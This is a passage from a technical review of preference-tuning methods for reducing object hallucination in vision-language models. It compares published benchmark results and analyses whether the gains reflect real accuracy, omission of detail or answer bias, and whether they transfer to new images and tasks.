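| AMBER Hal (%) | lower | 36.4 | 35.7 | 29.4 | 28.0 |
| Object HalBench, per caption (%) | lower | 54.7 | 43.3 | 45.3 | 39.7 |
| AMBER Cover (%) | higher | 51.0 | 58.4 | 56.6 | 57.4 |
| POPE F1 (%) | higher | 85.8 | 84.3 | 84.3 | 85.9 |
| GQA (%) | higher | 62.0 | 45.3 | 56.8 | 59.8 |
| SEED-Bench (%) | higher | 66.1 | 57.8 | 54.7 | 64.8 |
| MME perception | higher | 1,510.7 | 1,409.4 | 1,387.1 | 1,406.6 |

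DA-DPO beats DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ by 7.7 points on AMBER's hallucination rate and by 14.5 points on GQA. Against DPO at $\beta = 0.3$, those leads shrink to 1.4 and 3.0 points, so most of the original gains probably come from staying closer to the starting model. The leads on SEED-Bench and Object HalBench don't shrink, which suggests that the reweighting itself also helps. It is less clear how much it helps, because the paper gives no error margins for these scores and plain DPO's SEED-Bench accuracy varied between 47.9% and 57.7% as $\beta$ changed, with no steady trend.

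Results varied with the starting model. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, plain DPO raised AMBER's hallucination rate from 33.9% to 45.7%, while DA-DPO lowered it slightly, to 32.2%. The same model's SEED-Bench accuracy fell from 67.5% to 53.5% with DPO and to 61.4% with DA-DPO. On the newer LLaVA-OneVision-7B, DA-DPO almost preserved the GQA and SEED-Bench scores, but the LLaVA-Bench score fell from 80.0 to 73.7. In a smaller test on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, DA-DPO reduced hallucination but lowered POPE F1 from 88.6% to 80.6% and GQA accuracy from 62.5% to 56.4%.

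### Uneven learning or overfitting?

The growing gap between easy and hard pairs shows only uneven learning on its own, though Qiu and colleagues treat it as a sign of overfitting. Existing models already separate the easy pairs well, so even a model that generalises perfectly would probably improve faster on them. A test for memorisation would also need matching figures for the training pairs, but the team reported the gap only on held-out pairs. DA-DPO's smaller gap is partly a direct result of its loss, which stops widening the margin on easy pairs sooner.

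The drop in general performance strengthens the case for overfitting. With plain DPO at 0.1, GQA accuracy fell by almost 17 points while AMBER's hallucination rate barely changed. The model had clearly learned something from BPO that didn't help with other tasks. But that doesn't show that easy pairs were the cause, and two of the paper's experiments give mixed evidence on that question.

In one experiment, the team removed the easiest half of the pairs and trained with plain DPO on the rest. GQA accuracy rose from 45.3% to 56.3%, but SEED-Bench accuracy fell from 57.7% to 52.2%. In the other, they trained a separate model on each quarter of the data, ranked by difficulty. When CLIP estimated difficulty, the model trained on the hardest quarter hallucinated in 41.3% of Object HalBench captions, and the model trained on the easiest quarter did so in 52.7%. When LLaVA estimated it, the figures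 were 46.7% and 46.3%, so the harm attributed to easy pairs depends on which model estimates difficulty. Qiu and colleagues also suspect that the hardest quarter contains pairs whose rejected answer is actually correct.

The dataset seems to matter at least as much as difficulty. Plain DPO on 10,000 pairs from VLFeedback lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's scores by only 2.2 points on GQA and 2.6 on SEED-Bench, compared with 16.7 and 8.3 when trained on BPO. BPO is far larger, so the extra training may explain some of this difference. Tuning can also make a model forget skills that the preference pairs don't cover, even if what it learns from them is correct. Researchers could separate forgetting from a bias towards easy pairs by comparing DPO and DA-DPO models that have moved equally far from the starting model.

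### Learning preferences without the image

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested a different explanation in *mDPO* by tuning Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small vision-language model, on 10,000 VLFeedback pairs, once with the images and once without. The two models scored about the same on MMHal-Bench, which has 96 questions about images and uses GPT-4 to grade the answers from 0 to 6. The model trained without images may have done slightly better.

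This DPO result parallels the finding that text-only reward models ranked held-out pairs almost as well as ordinary reward models. It is weaker evidence, though, because DPO with images raised the score only from 2.11 to 2.28.

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, give a formula that shows how DPO can succeed on its own terms while neglecting the image. For a question $x$ and an image $m$, they split the model's preference for the chosen answer into two parts:

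$$\ln\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x,m)}{\pi(y_r \mid x,m)} = \underbrace{\ln\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi(y_r \mid x)}}_{\text{text alone}} + \underbrace{\ln\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x,m)}{\pi(y_c \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x,m)}{\pi(y_r \mid x)}}_{\text{added by the image}} .$$

The DPO loss depends only on the total. Suppose the total starts at 1.0, half from the text and half from the image, and tuning raises it to 9.0. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.37. It falls by the same amount even if the text part grows to 8.5 and the image part stays at 0.5.

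Feng and colleagues also looked for neglect of image content in the network's internal representations. They removed the key content from copies of 200 images, then compared the representations of the originals and the copies. These largely overlapped, both in LLaVA before tuning and in a DPO-tuned version. Because the overlap existed before tuning, the test suggests that DPO failed to correct the weakness but doesn't show that DPO caused it.

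### Preferences between images

mDPO adds a second kind of preference pair, in which the question and answer stay the same and the image changes. The original image $m$ is the chosen one, and a randomly cropped copy $m'$ is the rejected one. The additional loss is

$$-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x,m)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x,m)} - \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x,m')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x,m')}\right).$$

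If tuning changes the answer's probability by the same factor for both images, the two terms cancel and this loss stays at 0.69. The model can lower the loss only by responding to the difference between the images.

mDPO also has an anchor, which addresses another weakness of DPO. Suppose tuning lowers the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 and that of the rejected answer by 12. With $\beta = 0.1$, the difference in reward is 1.0, the same as if the chosen answer had gained 6 and the rejected one had lost 4. Ordinary DPO treats the two outcomes as equally good, although in the first case the model has become less likely to write the good answer. The anchor adds $-\ln\sigma(r_c)$ to the loss, which is 0.80 in the first case and 0.44 in the second.

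| Model and tuning | MMHal-Bench score | Object HalBench, per caption (%) | AMBER Hal (%) | AMBER Cover (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-3B, untuned | 2.11 | 43.0 | 64.9 | 75.6 |
| Bunny-3B, DPO | 2.28 | 44.3 | 58.9 | 74.1 |
| Bunny-3B, mDPO | 2.96 | 27.0 | 37.7 | 67.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, untuned | 2.19 | 54.7 | 34.7 | 51.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, DPO | 2.14 | 49.0 | 34.5 | 55.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, mDPO | 2.39 | 35.7 | 24.5 | 52.4 |

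Most of Bunny's improvement depended on the image preferences. Its MMHal-Bench score was 2.36 without them and 2.50 without the anchor. About half of mDPO's advantage over DPO came from questions with a false premise about the picture, one of the benchmark's eight question types. The average score on these questions rose from 1.50 to 4.17, as one would expect if the model had started to check questions against the image.

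PEA-DPO chooses the rejected image more carefully. It makes 30 copies of each image, hides a random 9% of each copy, and keeps the copy with the lowest CLIP similarity to the original, on the assumption that this copy has lost the most important content. It also replaces the DPO loss with one that drops to zero once the preferred option leads by a set margin, so training stops widening the gap in pairs that the model already separates well. For pairs of answers, the margin is 1.5 in average log-probability per token, so a lead of 0.7 gives a loss of 0.8.

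With these changes, the share of Object HalBench captions containing a hallucinated object fell from 53.6% to 4.3% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Results on general benchmarks were mixed, with accuracy rising by 2.5 points on MMStar and 2.8 on AI2D (a test on diagrams) but falling by 1.3 and 1.9 points on the two parts of MMMU (a set of college-level questions). Feng and colleagues did not include plain DPO on the same data in their main comparison, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the image preferences and how much from the data or the new loss.

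Image preferences may also introduce a shortcut, because a model can tell an intact picture from a damaged one without reading its contents. In Feng and colleagues' tests, using completely black images as the rejected ones gave an MMHal-Bench score of 2.90, close to the 3.03 from their selected masks and better than the 2.69 from random crops. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the model learning to notice that a picture is present rather than what it shows.

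### A comparison on the same data

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* that mDPO's image loss leaves out a quantity its derivation requires. The term $Z$ cancels in ordinary DPO but not in this loss, because it differs between the two images.

The SymMPO method pairs each image with a similar one, obtains a correct answer for each, and then trains the model to prefer each image's own answer over the other image's. Each comparison involves a single image, so $Z$ cancels. A preference based on wording alone also can't succeed, because whatever it gains on one image it loses on the other.

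Liu, Song and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with all three methods on the same 21,400 image-prompt pairs, so the comparison is better controlled than most in this literature.

| Tuning | Object HalBench, per caption (%, lower is better) | MMHal-Bench score | AMBER yes/no accuracy (%) | HallusionBench accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5 | 2.26 | 71.8 | 41.7 |
| DPO | 12.9 | 2.44 | 71.3 | 40.2 |
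| mDPO | 19.9 | 2.71 | 80.6 | 42.8 |
| SymMPO | 19.5 | 2.89 | 82.6 | 44.3 |

Plain DPO made a large gain on captions, the best of any method, but did not improve accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions or on HallusionBench, which tests visual illusions and language bias. Its AMBER F1 rose from 74.5% to 82.6%, but a model can raise AMBER's version of F1 just by answering "no" more often. mDPO and SymMPO gained less on captions but improved on all four measures. In this experiment, image preferences helped the mitigation transfer to a new task.

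The team suggests that its training data caused the unexpected result on captions, because the automatically written reference captions often missed fine visual detail. Another possibility is that the DPO model wrote less. The team reports no coverage scores, so its results can't settle this.

### How much of the gain comes from saying less?

Alqahtani and colleagues report coverage as well as hallucination. Besides the plain DPO model described earlier, they trained three versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B that account for the severity of each hallucination. For two of these, vision-language models first checked the preference pairs and another model repaired some of the faulty ones. The best version reduced the share of Object HalBench captions with an unsupported object from 53.0% to 36.0%. AMBER coverage fell from 51.7% to between 49.6% and 50.4% in the four tuned models, and POPE F1 fell from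 84.18% to about 83.9% in the three with valid scores.

The fall from 53% to 36% is too large to be chance, but the ranking of the tuned models is much less certain. Object HalBench normally has 300 captions, so the best version's lead over plain DPO, 36.0% to 37.7%, amounts to five captions. Each result also comes from a single training run on the same starting model. The severity adjustment in the two versions with checked pairs probably had little effect on the result, since even for the worst errors it raised a pair's starting loss only from 0.69 to 0.72.

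If the POPE test had the usual 3,000 questions, the plain DPO model's precision and recall imply that it answered "yes" 28 fewer times than the untuned model, giving 12 fewer wrong "yes" answers and 16 fewer correct ones. The model had therefore become more cautious but not more accurate.

The same caution would improve a CHAIR score. CHAIR ignores omissions, so a model can lower its score by leaving out any object it is less confident about than average, even one that is more likely than not to be there. On AMBER, the plain DPO model had a CHAIR score of 5.2%, compared with 7.7% for the untuned model. The untuned model invented about 83 objects for every 1,000 real ones it mentioned. If coverage tracks the number of correct mentions, the DPO model mentioned about 965 real objects and invented 53 on the same images. Omitting 35 real objects and 30 invented ones could account for the entire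 improvement.

Dropping object mentions at random would not have changed CHAIR, because the false ones would have fallen in proportion. The model must therefore have become better at avoiding doubtful claims, which is useful but doesn't require it to recognize objects more accurately. Comparing the captions image by image would show whether the model replaced false claims with true ones or just removed them.

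The table repeats this rough calculation with AMBER scores for the other methods.

| Model and tuning | CHAIR (%) | Cover (%) | Change in correct mentions, per 1,000 | Change in false mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, DPO (Alqahtani and colleagues) | 7.7 → 5.2 | 51.7 → 49.9 | −35 | −30 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, PEA-DPO | 7.8 → 1.9 | 51.0 → 46.7 | −84 | −67 |
| Bunny-3B, mDPO | 9.8 → 4.9 | 75.6 → 67.4 | −108 | −63 |
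| LLaVA-1.5-7B, mDPO | 7.4 → 4.4 | 51.8 → 52.4 | +12 | −33 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, DA-DPO | 7.8 → 4.3 | 51.0 → 57.4 | +125 | −34 |

In the first three rows, the models dropped more correct mentions than false ones. This trade-off is avoidable, since the models in the last two rows invented fewer objects and mentioned more real ones. The training data may matter more than the method here, because plain DPO on BPO raised coverage more than DA-DPO did, and plain DPO on the VLFeedback pairs raised it more than mDPO did.

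Feng and colleagues tried to rule out shorter answers as the reason for PEA-DPO's advantage by measuring recall on Object HalBench. PEA-DPO's model mentioned 52.3% of the objects in the images, compared with 54.5% and 43.3% for two strong rival methods. This shows that its advantage over those methods doesn't come mainly from saying less. The paper doesn't report the untuned model's recall, so we can't tell how much recall the three methods lost, but the fall in AMBER coverage suggests that PEA-DPO did lose some correct detail.

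### DPO's implicit reward on unfamiliar data

When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, they left open how well it generalises to new data compared with an explicit reward model. Their early results suggested that models tuned by DPO and by reinforcement learning generalise similarly, but they called for a fuller study.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared how accurately explicit and implicit reward models rank text answers. They trained both kinds from three language models on each of three preference datasets, then tested them on held-out pairs and on five other datasets. The explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the in-distribution comparisons and over 90% of the out-of-distribution ones. Under distribution shift, the implicit model was about 3 percentage points less accurate on average and 7 points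 less at worst.

Changing the dataset affected accuracy much more than changing the kind of reward model did. Averaged over the nine combinations of language model and training set, accuracy fell from about 77% to 66% for explicit reward models and from about 77% to 63% for implicit ones.

Both sources of shift seemed to contribute. The implicit model did worse when other models wrote the answers to the same prompts, and when the texts to be summarised changed from Reddit posts to news articles. However, training the smallest language model on Chatbot Arena conversations gave an implicit model that scored about a point higher than the explicit one on two of the five other datasets and almost four points higher on RewardBench.

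Later work partly confirms these findings. In a small test, Razin and colleagues, including Lin, trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer answers that agree with a statement. Both kinds perfectly ranked a set of four agreeing and four disagreeing answers. On paraphrases of those answers, explicit models were still 100% accurate, but implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so training had taught the implicit models to prefer the wrong answer when the wording changed.

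The evidence on new subjects conflicts. Razin and colleagues found that implicit models trained on UltraFeedback matched or beat explicit ones on mathematics and code. Lin and colleagues used the same dataset, but their explicit model scored 83.0% on RewardBench's reasoning questions, which also cover mathematics and code, while their implicit model scored 71.7%. Razin and colleagues' evidence is stronger because they tested six language models, whereas the Lin result comes from one small model.

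*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how reward models handle diverse preferences, indirectly supports the general pattern. A DPO-tuned Llama model used as an implicit reward model ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly, compared with 62% to 70% for four explicit reward models. These models had different training data, so the gap can't be attributed to the type of reward alone.

None of these comparisons involved images, and a model that ranks answers poorly may still write good ones. Poor ranking matters most when developers use the implicit reward to label new training data. Lin and colleagues tuned a small model by DPO, had it write new answers, labelled these with either an explicit or an implicit reward model, and tuned it again. After two rounds, its win rate against GPT-4 had risen from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit model's labels, but only to 11.1% with the implicit model's.

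## Hallucination mitigation tested on new image sources and new tasks

Studies of hallucination mitigation often train and test on photographs from COCO or a similar collection, which makes it hard to judge whether gains carry over to new images or tasks. A few studies change the images, the list of objects or the task. In some, nearly all of the gain carried over, while in others a model improved on one kind of error and got worse on another.

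### COCO in training and testing

The usual CHAIR test is run on 500 COCO photographs. *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025), *Exposing Hallucinations To Suppress Them* (2025) and *MaskCD* (2025) all use it, although they propose quite different methods. *Seeing is Believing* (2024) points out that developers commonly fine-tune vision-language models on COCO, so the models under test have often been trained on similar photographs before any mitigation begins. Preference data can add to the overlap. For example, Zhou and colleagues built POVID from data that LLaVA had already been trained on.

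Even studies that use separate photographs for training and testing often take both sets from COCO. For example, *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Adaptively Constraining Information Flow* (2025) tests on 5,000 photographs that were not used to train its method, all from COCO's training set.

Some methods also use a hallucination benchmark or its metric in training. *Adversarial Orthogonal Disentanglement for LVLM Hallucination Mitigation* (2026) uses POPE both to learn its correction and to compare versions of the method. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) uses as a reward the share of mentioned objects that are in the image, which is one minus the per-object CHAIR score.

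*Hallucination-Aware Intermediate Representation Edit in Large Vision-Language Models* (Suo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has several of these overlaps. Its method, HIRE, edits the model's internal representations as it writes, without changing its weights. A small network selects which words need editing. The team trained it with a version of DPO on pairs of captions, using CHAIR to pick the better and worse caption in each pair. All the training photographs came from COCO, as did those for the CHAIR and POPE tests.

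Even so, the gain held on new images. With LLaVA-1.5, the per-object CHAIR score fell from 16.8% to 9.7% on COCO and from 8.0% to 4.6% on AMBER's separate photographs, a relative drop of just over 42% on both. AMBER coverage rose from 44.5% to 49.9%. That rise is less certain, because Qiu and colleagues measured 51.0% for the untuned model, though different settings could explain the difference between the two baselines. Overlap between training and test data is therefore a reason to run another test, but it doesn't prove that a gain is false.

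### Objects outside the list of 80

CHAIR checks captions only against COCO's 80 object types, as *THRONE* (2024) explains, so it covers "dog" and "bench" but not "fence" or "lamp".

Suppose a description names ten objects, four of them on the list. One of those four is invented, and so are three of the other six. The CHAIR score is 25%, although 40% of the objects are invented. If a method removes only the invented object that is on the list, CHAIR falls to zero, but three of the remaining nine objects, or 33%, are still invented.

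Ding, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MHSA*, reduce hallucination by correcting the model's attention to the image. For captions, they trained the correction only on words from CHAIR's list, and it acts only when the model is about to write one of them. It lowered the share of Flickr30k captions with a hallucinated object from 37.5% to 21.0%, but CHAIR doesn't measure whether the model also invented fewer objects outside its list, such as fences and lamps. It may not have, since in the reinforcement-learning experiments of Long, Zhang and colleagues, most of the coverage gained by training on COCO's labels did not extend to a wider list.

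Several measures cover a wider vocabulary. *ALOHa* (Petryk, Chan and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to pick out the objects in a caption, then matches them by meaning to objects from human captions and an object detector. It correctly identified 13.6% more hallucinated objects than CHAIR on COCO captions, and 30.8% more on NoCaps, a captioning benchmark with many objects that COCO doesn't label.

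*Mitigating Open-Vocabulary Caption Hallucinations* (Ben-Kish and Yanuka, 2024) introduces OpenCHAIR, which also changes the images. According to the survey *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), an image generator makes its pictures from captions that mention a wide range of objects. A language model then judges which objects in a new caption are hallucinated. However, a generated picture may contain things its caption never mentioned, so the judge could mark a correct statement as false.

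The NoCaps validation set has 4,500 real photographs from Open Images, a collection with 600 object classes, and groups them by how much their contents differ from COCO's categories. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) fine-tuned captioning models on COCO and then measured hallucination on both COCO and NoCaps.

*Seeing is Believing* reports NoCaps results for two widely used methods that change how a model generates each word. VCD compares the model's predictions for an image with those for a distorted copy and favours words that depend on the intact image. OPERA penalises a pattern of attention that often precedes hallucination. On the photographs furthest from COCO, OPERA lowered the share of captions with a hallucinated object for all three models tested, by 2.1 to 7.4 points. VCD lowered it for one model but raised it for the other two, in one case from 51.3% to 56.9%. Where OPERA's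 gain was largest, it also made the captions about 18% shorter, so some of that gain may reflect less detail.

Neither method involves preference tuning, and OpenCHAIR or NoCaps results for preference-tuned models are hard to find. The nearest case is MOCHa, a reinforcement-learning method that Ben-Kish and Yanuka introduced along with OpenCHAIR. It rewards captions for being accurate and adequately detailed, and doesn't use preference pairs. MOCHa improved a range of captioning models on OpenCHAIR, which is evidence that training can reduce hallucination beyond the 80 categories.

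### Attention correction on COCO and Objects365

Ding and colleagues also ran a proper transfer experiment on yes/no questions. A small network, the detector, uses how strongly the vision-language model attends to each part of the image as it answers to predict whether the answer is a hallucination. If the detector predicts a hallucination, another small network adds a correction to the attention, and the model answers with the corrected version. The vision-language model's weights never change.

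The team trained the correction on questions about one photo collection and tested it on questions about another. The questions follow POPE's format, and the table gives F1 scores as percentages. Objects365 is a large photo collection with labels for 365 kinds of object.

| Model | Tested on | No correction | Trained on COCO | Trained on Objects365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | COCO | 86.50 | 94.16 | 95.77 |
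| InternVL2-8B | Objects365 | 82.77 | 90.57 | 90.71 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | COCO | 84.53 | 92.27 | 93.97 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Objects365 | 80.69 | 89.50 | 91.47 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | COCO | 85.55 | 92.97 | 93.48 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Objects365 | 82.06 | 91.02 | 91.16 |

With InternVL2-8B, training on COCO raised the Objects365 score by 7.8 points, almost as much as the 7.9 points from training on Objects365 itself. LLaVA lost the most in transfer but still gained 8.8 points, compared with 10.8 from training on Objects365. For all three models, corrections trained on Objects365 did better on COCO than those trained on COCO.

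In the paper's section on "dataset generalization", the team trained a new correction for each dataset and tested it on the same dataset. Qwen2.5-VL's F1 rose from 82.06% to 91.16% on Objects365 and from 79.86% to 87.12% on ImageNet. These results show that the training recipe works on several datasets without changes to its settings, but not that a correction learned on one dataset works on another.

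The transfer results are strong, but the correction may just push models towards answering "yes" rather than help them recognise hallucinations. The correct answer is "yes" for half of POPE's questions, but in all six uncorrected tests in the table the models answered "yes" only 39.6% to 45.6% of the time. Pushing a model towards "yes" would therefore help on both collections, whatever the photographs show.

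Qwen2.5-VL's results on COCO fit this explanation. Recall rose from 77.6% to 93.4%, while precision fell from 95.3% to 92.5%. Over 3,000 questions, the model gave about 237 more correct "yes" answers, but its "yes" answers about absent objects roughly doubled, from 58 to 113. A useful control would lower the uncorrected model's threshold for answering "yes" and measure how much of the gain remains.

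Open Images would be a harder test of transfer. Uncorrected InternVL2 and LLaVA answered "yes" to about 61% of the questions there, so a correction that shifted their answers towards "yes" would worsen their bias. Ding and colleagues tested on Open Images, but only with corrections trained on it.

*Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression* (2026) reports transfer between text and images, a larger change of domain. Its method filters patterns associated with hallucination out of a model's internal representations. A filter learned from HaluEval, a dataset of hallucinations in text, lowered the share of Gemma3-4B's image captions that contained a hallucinated object from 32.8% to 26.6%. A filter learned from image descriptions raised the model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of text questions that invite common misconceptions, from 24.8% to 30.1%. A bias towards "yes"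 can't explain these gains, because neither test consists of yes/no questions. However, the experiment didn't compare these filters with ones learned from the test domain, so it doesn't show how much of the possible gain transferred.

### Preference-tuned models on other visual tasks

*Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (Nam and Jeong, 2026) has the broadest comparison for preference tuning. Nam and Jeong tested versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B on captioning and on several tasks unlike captioning. MMVP has questions about pairs of images that CLIP encodes similarly, and CV-Bench covers skills such as counting and judging which object is closer. In the table, higher scores are better on every test except Object HalBench, where lower is better.

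| Tuning | Object HalBench, per caption (%) | HallusionBench (%) | MMStar (%) | MMVP (%) | CV-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | 46.8 | 33.4 | 23.3 | 61.9 |
| POVID | 31.6 | 46.5 | 33.6 | 25.3 | 62.6 |
| RLAIF-V | 8.6 | 35.1 | 34.0 | 24.0 | 42.4 |
| OPA-DPO | 8.6 | 47.9 | 32.8 | 28.0 | 59.5 |
| SENTINEL | 5.3 | 47.6 | 33.6 | 24.6 | 61.9 |
| ViPSy | 4.0 | 48.1 | 35.4 | 30.6 | 64.4 |

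RLAIF-V and OPA-DPO have identical caption scores, but RLAIF-V is 12.8 points worse on HallusionBench and 17.1 points worse on CV-Bench, differences that testing only captions would miss. The scores don't show whether the RLAIF-V model lost visual skill or became worse at answering in the required format.

SENTINEL shows the more common pattern, in which a large gain on captions brings almost no gain on other tasks. The share of captions with a hallucinated object fell by about 90%, while the other four scores changed by 1.3 points or less, so the tuning also did little harm to the skills they measure.

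ViPSy, Nam and Jeong's own method, is the only one in the table that improved every score by more than a point. The model first captions a photograph several times, and an image generator draws a picture from each caption. A larger model, the judge, compares these pictures with the original and lists the contents that recur. LLaVA then writes new descriptions guided by the list, and the judge picks the best and worst grounded as a preference pair. The list isn't needed after training.

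The advantage over SENTINEL on Object HalBench is only four captions, if the benchmark has its usual 300. The gain over the untuned model on MMVP is 11 of 150 image pairs. The training photographs come from Visual Genome, which shares many of its images with COCO, but the share of answers with a hallucinated object also fell on AMBER's separate photographs, from 36.8% to 9.6%.

One of Nam and Jeong's experiments suggests that tuning reduces LLaVA's hallucinations more when LLaVA writes the training descriptions itself. Its average over five hallucination measures fell from 25.2 before tuning to 3.7 with its own descriptions, but only to between 11.2 and 16.0 when other vision-language models wrote the descriptions from the same lists. Two of the three other models were far larger than LLaVA, so weaker writing is an unlikely explanation for the gap. Preference pairs may transfer better to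 a model's future answers when they resemble what it already writes.

### Story writing

All these tests treat any mention of an absent object as an error, but a user who asks for a story about a photograph may want the model to invent a wolf. *VOPE* (Long, Shan and colleagues, 2025) therefore asks the model about each object it mentioned, with questions such as "Is there a wolf in the image?" If the model answers no and the image has no wolf, *VOPE* counts the wolf as legitimate imagination.

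The answers give two error rates. Hal-D is the share of objects the model labels as present in the image that are actually absent, which is close to the ordinary meaning of hallucination. Hal-I is the share of objects it labels as absent that are actually present. For example, if a story includes 100 objects and the model labels 90 as present, but 18 of those are absent, Hal-D is 20%. If it labels the other ten as absent, but two of those are present, Hal-I is also 20%.

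The team applied five mitigation methods that don't use preference tuning to LLaVA-1.5. Besides VCD and OPERA, they tried DoLa, which compares predictions from different layers of the network, *HALC* (2024), which compares different views of the image, and VTI, which shifts the model's internal representations. Earlier tests of HALC had used CHAIR and POPE on COCO. VOPE's 5,000 photographs also come from COCO, so it tests HALC on a new task with the same image source.

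| Method | Hal-D, captions (%) | Hal-D, stories (%) | Hal-I, captions (%) | Hal-I, stories (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | 19.6 | 17.0 | 13.6 |
| DoLa | 20.5 | 20.6 | 17.7 | 16.7 |
| OPERA | 20.0 | 19.7 | 17.1 | 13.8 |
| VCD | 17.3 | 17.7 | 20.6 | 19.1 |
| HALC | 17.4 | 17.6 | 17.0 | 15.1 |
| VTI | 9.3 | 12.1 | 38.9 | 25.5 |

Most of the reduction in ordinary hallucination (Hal-D) carried over from captions to stories. VTI lowered Hal-D by 10.5 points in captions and 7.5 in stories, and VCD and HALC kept most of their smaller gains. None of the methods reduced the opposite error, denying real objects (Hal-I), in stories. Long, Shan and colleagues conclude that the methods fail to generalise to imagination tasks, but this is true only of Hal-I.

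The rise in Hal-I can also exaggerate the harm, because the rate depends on how many objects the model says are imaginary. In captions, LLaVA labeled 7.2% of the objects it mentioned as imaginary without VTI and 3.1% with it. Multiplying these shares by Hal-I shows that wrongly denied objects made up about 1.2% of all mentioned objects in both cases. Hal-I more than doubled because the model mentioned fewer truly imaginary objects. In stories, the harm was real but modest, with the share of wrongly denied objects rising from 1.1% to 1.6% with VTI and to 2.2% with VCD.

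Hal-I also depends on the wording of the question. When the question was whether an object was "physically depicted", LLaVA's Hal-I in captions rose from 19.3% to 46.0%, because the model denied many visible objects. A method that makes a model less likely to answer "yes" could therefore lower Hal-D and raise Hal-I without changing the model's ability to recognize objects. The DPO model of Alqahtani and colleagues answered "yes" slightly less often after tuning, so it might show the same pattern, but VOPE's comparison didn't include a preference-tuned model.

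### Conflicting text and images

Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, tested DPO on a new task, though the aim was to stop a model from relying on misleading images rather than from hallucinating objects. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B a question with two passages, one as ordinary text and the other as a picture of text. The passages supported different wrong answers to a question the model could already answer correctly.

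To measure which passage the model believed, the team used

$$G = 100 \times \frac{I - T}{I + T},$$

where $I$ is the share of questions on which the model gave the image's answer and $T$ is the share on which it gave the text's answer. If the shares are 60% and 20%, $G$ is 50. A negative value means that the model followed the text more often.

The training data came from NQ-SWAP, a question-answering dataset whose passages have the correct answer replaced by another name. Each passage was shown as an image. The chosen answer was the true one, and the rejected answer was the one in the image. The test questions probably came from a different dataset, because the untuned model's scores on them are close to its scores on ConflictQA and far from its scores on NQ-SWAP. The table also shows a separate experiment with supervised fine-tuning.

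| Training | G, image first | G, text first |
|---|---|---|
| None | −68.9 | 68.5 |
| DPO | −88.1 | 65.6 |
| None (fine-tuning experiment) | −69.0 | 73.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −67.1 | 52.0 |

Before training, the model mostly followed whichever source came last. With the text first, it followed the image 5.3 times as often as the text, and DPO slightly reduced this to 4.8 times. With the image first, it followed the text 5.4 times as often as the image, and DPO increased this to about 16 times. Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO moved the model towards text instead of making it treat the two sources more evenly.

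The preference for text could have grown stronger without the model following the text more often. If $T$ stays at 54% while $I$ falls from 10% to 3.4%, $G$ moves from −69 to −88. DPO may just have taught the model to ignore misleading images, as intended. But the effect was weakest when the text came first, which is when the model was most inclined to follow the image. Training also didn't remove the model's tendency to follow the last passage.

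Supervised fine-tuning did better with the text first and caused no harm in the other order. However, the fine-tuning data also included images paired with descriptions that didn't match them, so the better result could come from this extra variety rather than from the training method.

### Medical, chart, document and satellite images

A brief search found no study that measured hallucination in a preference-tuned model on medical, chart, document or satellite images, though such studies may exist. The experiment with conflicting passages comes closest to a document test because its images were pictures of text. However, the text was rendered cleanly by computer, without the tables, handwriting or poor scans of real documents.

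*Context Blindness in DPO* (Ko, Park and colleagues, 2026) is the best available study of preference tuning for hallucination. The researchers gave models an image with a helpful caption and measured how much the caption strengthened the preference for the correct answer. The caption made almost no difference in DPO-tuned models. They call this context blindness, although a model that had already extracted the same facts from the image would also gain little from a caption. They added a term to the DPO loss that rewards a larger preference gap when the caption is present.

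For Qwen2-VL-2B, this tuning lowered the share of Object HalBench captions with a hallucinated object by 36%. Ko and colleagues report that the tuned model kept its general performance on ScienceQA, whose school science questions include diagrams, and on TextVQA, which requires reading text in photographs. Neither benchmark measures hallucination separately from other mistakes, so these results don't show that the model hallucinated less on diagrams or text in photographs.

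The standard measures would be little use in a specialist test. Almost nothing in a chest X-ray or a bar chart is on CHAIR's list of 80 objects, and the important errors are different, such as reporting a finding on the wrong side of the body or misreading a value. Omissions may also matter more, because leaving a fracture out of a radiology report is usually a more serious error than leaving a bench out of a photograph caption. A model that learned to avoid false statements by saying less could therefore score well on COCO but do more harm in a clinic.

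## How to test whether a mitigation gain carries over to a new domain

The transfer studies described so far are hard to compare because many changed several things at once and few reported error margins. A better test can use existing techniques, but it needs a precise claim, images that were not used in training, and the same measurements in both domains before and after the mitigation.

### Setting up the comparison

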